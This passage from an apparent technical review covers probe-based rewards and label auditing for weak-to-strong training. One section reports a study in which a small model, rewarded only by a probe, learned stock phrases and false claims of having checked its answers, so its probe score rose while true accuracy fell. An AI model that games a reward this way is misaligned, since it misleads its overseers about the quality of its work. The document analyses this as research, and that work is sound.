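Training raised the share of puzzles in the target range from 10.1% to 20.0% for a 3-billion-parameter solver and from 5.3% to 12.6% for a 7-billion-parameter one. The researchers measured these shares by running the solver on new puzzles, so a student that had only learned to score well on the probe would have shown no gain. The probe also worked for training task-writing models from two other families, which suggests that the probe and the student don't have to share a network.

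Optimising against a single probe made the tasks collapse towards one topic. Wolf and colleagues reduced this by scoring each task with several probes and using the lowest score, so that a task had to satisfy all of them. This version still raised the share of useful tasks by 86% relative to the untrained model. They also tried refitting the probe during training, using tasks it had scored highly but the solver had failed. This corrects the probe's mistakes as they appear but requires new solver runs.

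*Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (Jia, Chang and colleagues, 2026) combined a probe with a task reward in a system that answers questions from supplied documents. Jia and colleagues fitted the probe once, to true and false answers from the TruthfulQA benchmark. They froze the probe and the underlying model so that the reward wouldn't shift during training. The reward was a score for matching the reference answer, minus the probe's estimate of hallucination risk. Across three models, the share of answers containing unsupported claims was 3.3 to 10.7 percentage points lower than with the strongest rival system.

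### When the score rises and accuracy falls

A student project at Stanford shows how badly a probe reward can fail. Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026), in *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, used a model with 0.5 billion parameters and a puzzle in which it must combine a few given numbers to reach a target. Their linear probe identified correct solutions with an AUC of 0.98. They then made the probe's score the only reward and tracked the true accuracy separately:

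| Training step | Average probe score | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 57% |
| 20 | 0.56 | 58% |
| 40 | 0.69 | 53% |
| 60 | 0.95 | 39% |
| 99 | 0.99 | 32% |

In a second run, which started from an earlier version of the model, accuracy fell from 30% to 17%. Every output from that run contained at least three stock features, such as the phrase "step by step", numbered steps or a claim to have verified the answer, compared with only 15% of outputs from the model used to fit the probe. In that model's outputs, these features were moderately correlated with correct answers, so the probe had apparently learned the style along with the mathematics. After training on the probe's score, the correlation was close to zero.

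The probe's weights were fixed, but Yeung and Ramaswamy regularly replaced the network it read with the latest version of the student. This made their setup closer to a live probe than Goodfire's was, so their results can't show whether freezing the network as well would have prevented the collapse. It might not have helped much, because the stock phrases were in the text and a frozen network would have processed them too.

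Using the same probe to pick the best of 16 finished answers raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%. Training did not collapse when the researchers multiplied the probe's score by an exact check of the answer, which limited the reward for a wrong answer to 0.1. However, that safeguard requires a way to check every answer, and people mostly want a probe for tasks where they can't check the answers.

Choosing by an internal score doesn't always help, either. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* reports that selecting a robot's actions by features inside its control model greatly increased the internal reward but didn't make the robot succeed more often. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into simpler parts.

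Several differences could explain why Goodfire's student improved while the Stanford one collapsed. Gemma is 24 times larger, its probes learned from far more labels, and its reward included separate checks on the text. The penalty for moving away from the original model was set to 0.02 for Gemma and 0.001 for the Stanford model, although the two training methods may not apply it on the same scale. Neither experiment varied these factors one at a time. Goodfire also stopped at 360 steps, when the correction rate was still rising, so its results can't show whether longer training would have raised the probe's score at the expense of accuracy.

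## Checking probe labels against a small set of true labels

A few hundred true labels can be enough to tell whether probe labels are more accurate than the weak labels they would replace. The most efficient way to use them is to check only examples where the two sets of labels disagree.

### The disagreement audit

Take a task with two classes and hard labels. Where the probe and the weak supervisor agree, both are right or both are wrong, so relabelling changes nothing. Where they disagree, exactly one is right. Let d be the share of examples on which they disagree, and a the share of those disagreements that the probe gets right. Relabelling corrects a share d·a of all the labels and spoils a share d·(1 − a), so

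gain in accuracy = d·a − d·(1 − a) = d(2a − 1)

The experimenter can count d without any true labels and needs them only to estimate a.

Suppose the two sets disagree on 15% of the training examples. An expert checks 200 of these disagreements, picked at random, and finds that the probe is right on 120. Then a is about 0.6, and the estimated gain is 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03, or 3 points. The standard error of a is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200) = 0.035. Multiplying by 2d gives a standard error of 1.04 points for the gain, so the 95% interval runs from about 1 to 5 points.

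If the expert had checked 200 examples from the whole dataset, only about 30 would have been disagreements, and the interval would have run from about −2 to 8 points. Matching the audit's precision would take about 1,400 true labels.

An exact test can also check whether the probe is better than the supervisor. If it were no better, each disagreement would be like a fair coin flip, and the probe would be right in 120 or more of 200 disagreements only 0.3% of the time. Uzunoğlu and colleagues used this test to compare their students, counting only the test items that one student got right and the other got wrong.

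With more than two classes, the probe and the weak supervisor can disagree and both be wrong. The gain is then d(a − b), where b is the share of disagreements that the weak supervisor gets right.

The estimate of the probe's accuracy is too optimistic if the experimenter has already used the audited examples to fit the probe or to choose its layer or regularization penalty. Auditing ten probes and keeping the best one has a similar effect, so that probe needs another audit on a fresh sample.

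The audit measures only the difference in accuracy between the two sets of labels. If 90% of the agreed labels in the example are right, the weak labels are 82.5% accurate and the probe labels 85.5%. If only 60% are right, the weak labels are 57% accurate and the probe labels 60%. Checking a small random sample of the agreed labels is enough to tell these cases apart.

Labels can often be wrong even when two sources agree on them. In *Label-Free Role-Aware Segmentation of Classroom Recordings* (2026), an annotator listened to clips where a transcript and a model agreed about who was speaking, and clips where they disagreed. The transcript was right 96.5% of the time when both labeled the speaker as the teacher, but it was wrong for 56.5% of the audited time when both labeled the speaker as a student.

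### Why more accurate labels can train a worse student

The less accurate set of labels can train the more accurate student, because a student doesn't copy every mistake in its labels. It may copy a larger share of the probe's mistakes than of the supervisor's, because the probe's may be easier to learn. Suppose the weak labels are 82.5% accurate and the probe labels 85.5%, as above. A student that copies 60% of the supervisor's mistakes and makes no others is wrong on 10.5% of items. A student that copies 90% of the probe's mistakes and makes no others is wrong on 13.1%.

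Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, analyse this problem for linear students and squared error. For a student fitted by least squares without a penalty, their result extends the one by Charikar and colleagues to students that can't represent the truth exactly. With enough data,

student's error = error after training on true labels + the part of the label error it can represent

In one example, the weak supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other.

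Relabelling may not improve the student even if an audit finds that the probe labels are much more accurate than the weak labels. Suppose the probe and the student are both unpenalised least-squares fits on the same activations. The probe labels are then exactly the part of the weak labels that the student can represent, so the student makes the same predictions whichever set it is fitted to. Finetuning a whole network is not linear, so students trained on the two sets would probably differ, but we couldn't predict from the audit which would be better.

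Label accuracy is still a useful guide when the differences are large. *Training Lightweight Gaze Models without Target Gaze Annotation* (2026) compared ten sources of labels for models that predict where a person is looking. The rank correlation between label error and the student's test error was about 0.9 for both sizes of student. But the paper recommends using label error only to detect large differences between sources, and a gain of 3 points may not be large enough.

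In *Distilling Directional Verification* (2026), student accuracy followed label accuracy because the students reproduced their labels on more than 97% of queries. Weak-to-strong training relies on students not copying their labels this closely. When Burns and colleagues trained students on labels with equal accuracy but different patterns of mistakes, the results varied widely.

The final test is therefore to train one student on each set of labels, with the same settings, and score both on held-out true labels. Here too, the expert can label fewer items by checking only those where the students disagree. If the students disagree on 800 of 10,000 unlabelled test items, the expert can check a random 200 of the 800. It is best to repeat the training with several random seeds, because even two students trained on the same labels will disagree on some items.

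### When AUC and accuracy disagree

AUC can rank the two sets of labels differently from accuracy. Suppose one proposed answer in ten is right. If the weak supervisor labels every answer "wrong", its labels are 90% accurate but have an AUC of 0.5. If the probe's labels are correct for 80% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones, they are 80% accurate but have an AUC of 0.8. For hard labels, AUC is the average of the accuracies on the two classes, so the rare class counts as much as the common one.

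The cut-off for turning soft labels into hard ones matters too. If a probe gives every right answer 0.9 and every wrong answer 0.7, its AUC is 1, but a cut-off of 0.5 marks everything "right". Moving the cut-off to 0.8 makes every label correct. EleutherAI's parameter sweeps measured only AUC, so they don't show which hard labels would have been more accurate.

Different label sources may also use different cut-offs. *Report-Derived Labels, an Image Teacher and the Gap to Expert Labels* (2026) compared labels taken from radiologists' reports and an image model's predictions against expert labels for 58 knee scans. The image model's largest advantage in AUC was on effusion (fluid in the joint). The reports mentioned effusion 88% of the time but often called it absent, which suggests that the radiologists and the experts used different cut-offs for it.

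An experimenter who plans to train on hard labels should fix the cut-off before the audit, because moving it changes which examples the probe and the weak supervisor label differently. The formula d(2a − 1) applies only to accuracy, because AUC can change even where the hard labels agree.

### Choosing the validation data

Experimenters also need labels to decide when to stop training and which settings to use. If they use weak labels for this, a student that imitates the supervisor perfectly will score 100%. If the supervisor is 80% accurate, a student that is 90% accurate and makes independent mistakes will match only 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the weak labels, so experimenters would choose the imitator. Validating on probe labels similarly favours students that imitate the probe.

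In the gaze experiments, validating students on their own imperfect labels gave misleading scores. Two students validated this way had errors of 0.174 and 0.172, seemingly better than the 0.210 of a student trained and validated on human annotations.

On their text tasks, Burns and colleagues found that stopping each student's training at its best point according to true labels gave a PGR 10 percentage points higher than stopping according to weak labels. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, the difference was 15 points with ordinary training but only about 5 with the confidence loss, which makes the student imitate its supervisor less.

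*From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) proves that, in one idealised setting with plenty of data, the student reaches a point early in training where it fits all the correctly labelled examples and generalises better than its supervisor. But knowing that a good stopping point exists isn't enough to find it without true labels.

Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Weaker Than You Think*, tested the choice of validation data more broadly, using five training methods and eight English text datasets. Many of the weak labels came from simple rules, such as keyword matching. With true validation labels, every method produced models more accurate than the weak labels. With weak validation labels, the models barely improved on the weak labels and were no better than models with randomly chosen settings. About 30 true labels per class were usually enough for most of the benefit.

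Reusing true validation labels can also make scores on them misleading. If an experimenter tries many methods and keeps the one that scores best, some of its lead will be luck. Burns and colleagues checked their methods against true labels many times during development, so they set aside GPT-4 and about half of the text tasks until the methods were settled.

### A calibrated threshold for filtering

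For filtering, the experimenter needs to know how many false labels will remain above a given trust score. Uzunoğlu and colleagues estimate this from a small calibration set with true labels. Let n be the number of calibration examples that score above the threshold, and r the share of those with false weak labels. If the experimenter fixed the threshold in advance, the true share of false labels is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

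r + √(log(1/δ) / (2n))

The logarithm is natural. With 5% observed error and δ = 0.05, the bound is 8.9% for n = 1,000 and 10.5% for n = 500. Only the threshold with n = 1,000 would therefore meet a 10% target, although the observed error is the same for both.

In practice, the experimenter tries many thresholds and keeps the lowest one that meets the target, so one is more likely to pass by luck. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by dividing δ by the number of thresholds tried. The table gives the corrected bound for 5% observed error and an overall δ of 0.05.

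| Calibration examples above the threshold | 1 threshold | 100 thresholds | 3,000 thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10.5% | 13.7% | 15.5% |
| 1,000 | 8.9% | 11.2% | 12.4% |
| 3,000 | 7.2% | 8.6% | 9.3% |

Uzunoğlu and colleagues tested the method on chess puzzles, with 3,000 calibration examples, a target of at most 10% false labels and δ = 0.1. They chose a threshold of 0.895, which kept 16.1% of the unlabelled pool. Fewer than 10% of the kept examples had false labels.

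However, they used the bound for a single fixed threshold after trying about 3,000. After correcting for the number of thresholds tried, the lowest bound for any threshold was about 15.1%, so none met the target. They suggest trying only about 100 thresholds, or choosing the threshold on one part of the calibration set and computing the bound on another. With 100 thresholds and 5% observed error, about 1,400 calibration examples must score above the threshold for the bound to fall to 10%, compared with about 460 for a single threshold. Splitting the set avoids the correction but leaves fewer examples for computing the bound.

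The guarantee also requires the calibration examples to come from the same distribution as the data being filtered. For example, *Accelerating interatomic potential development through student-driven exploration and reliability-aware distillation* (2026) reports that, in models that predict the forces between atoms, a threshold that worked for one set of atomic structures let through harmful label errors in another.

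Using confidence scores to choose which labels to replace can even be worse than choosing at random. In the gaze study, the researchers replaced 52% of one detector's labels with human annotations. The error was 0.134 when they replaced the labels with the lowest confidence and 0.118 when they chose the labels at random.

### Auditing or training with the true labels

An experimenter with 200 true labels could also fit the probe to them, or train the student on them directly. Zhu and colleagues found that true labels were most useful for validation when there were only a few per class. Once there were about 10 to 20 per class, training on them alone usually beat one of the best weak-label methods, which used them only for validation. Reaching that point took 50 to 400 labelled sentences on tasks that required finding names in text.

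Finetuning first on the weak labels and then on the true ones matched or beat more elaborate methods that were also finetuned on the true labels afterwards. With 50 true labels per class, though, using the weak labels added less than 1% on six of the eight datasets. These experiments used RoBERTa-base, a small language model from 2019, and didn't include relabelling with a probe, but anyone who has true labels should still compare relabelling with this two-stage baseline.

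Audited disagreements may be especially good training data. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, the second stage worked best when about half of the true labels contradicted the weak ones, and much less well when fewer than 30% did. In the audit above, 120 of the 200 true labels (60%) contradict the weak label. The experimenter can therefore run the audit first and then train on the same labels, as long as they keep a separate set for the final test.

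Fitting the probe to the true labels could improve it more than any audit, but a few hundred labels may not be enough. Uzunoğlu and colleagues' trust function for chess kept improving well beyond 1,000 labels. With out-of-fold prediction, each true label can be used both to fit the probe and to test it. This works best with a random sample of all the data, which takes more labels than checking only disagreements.

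If a probe fitted to weak labels already exists, it makes sense to start by checking its labels against the true ones. A poor result rules out that probe before any finetuning, and the true labels can still be used for training.

### When the task has no true labels

Without true labels, the disagreement rate still limits how much relabelling can change label accuracy, but it is unknown whether accuracy rises or falls. More unlabelled data generally won't settle this. Li and Cai construct two cases with identical unlabelled data, weak labels and students, where the student is more accurate than its supervisor in one case and less accurate in the other. Any method that uses no true labels will be wrong at least half the time in one of the two cases. However, comparing two given linear students requires estimating only one unknown number, so even a few true labels help.

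Researchers can use true labels from a related task to test the whole procedure before applying it to the real task. Canavan and colleagues recommend testing on datasets that, like those in their stress test, reproduce the difficulties expected in the real application. A method that fails such a test is a poor choice for the real task, but one that passes could still fail there without anyone noticing.
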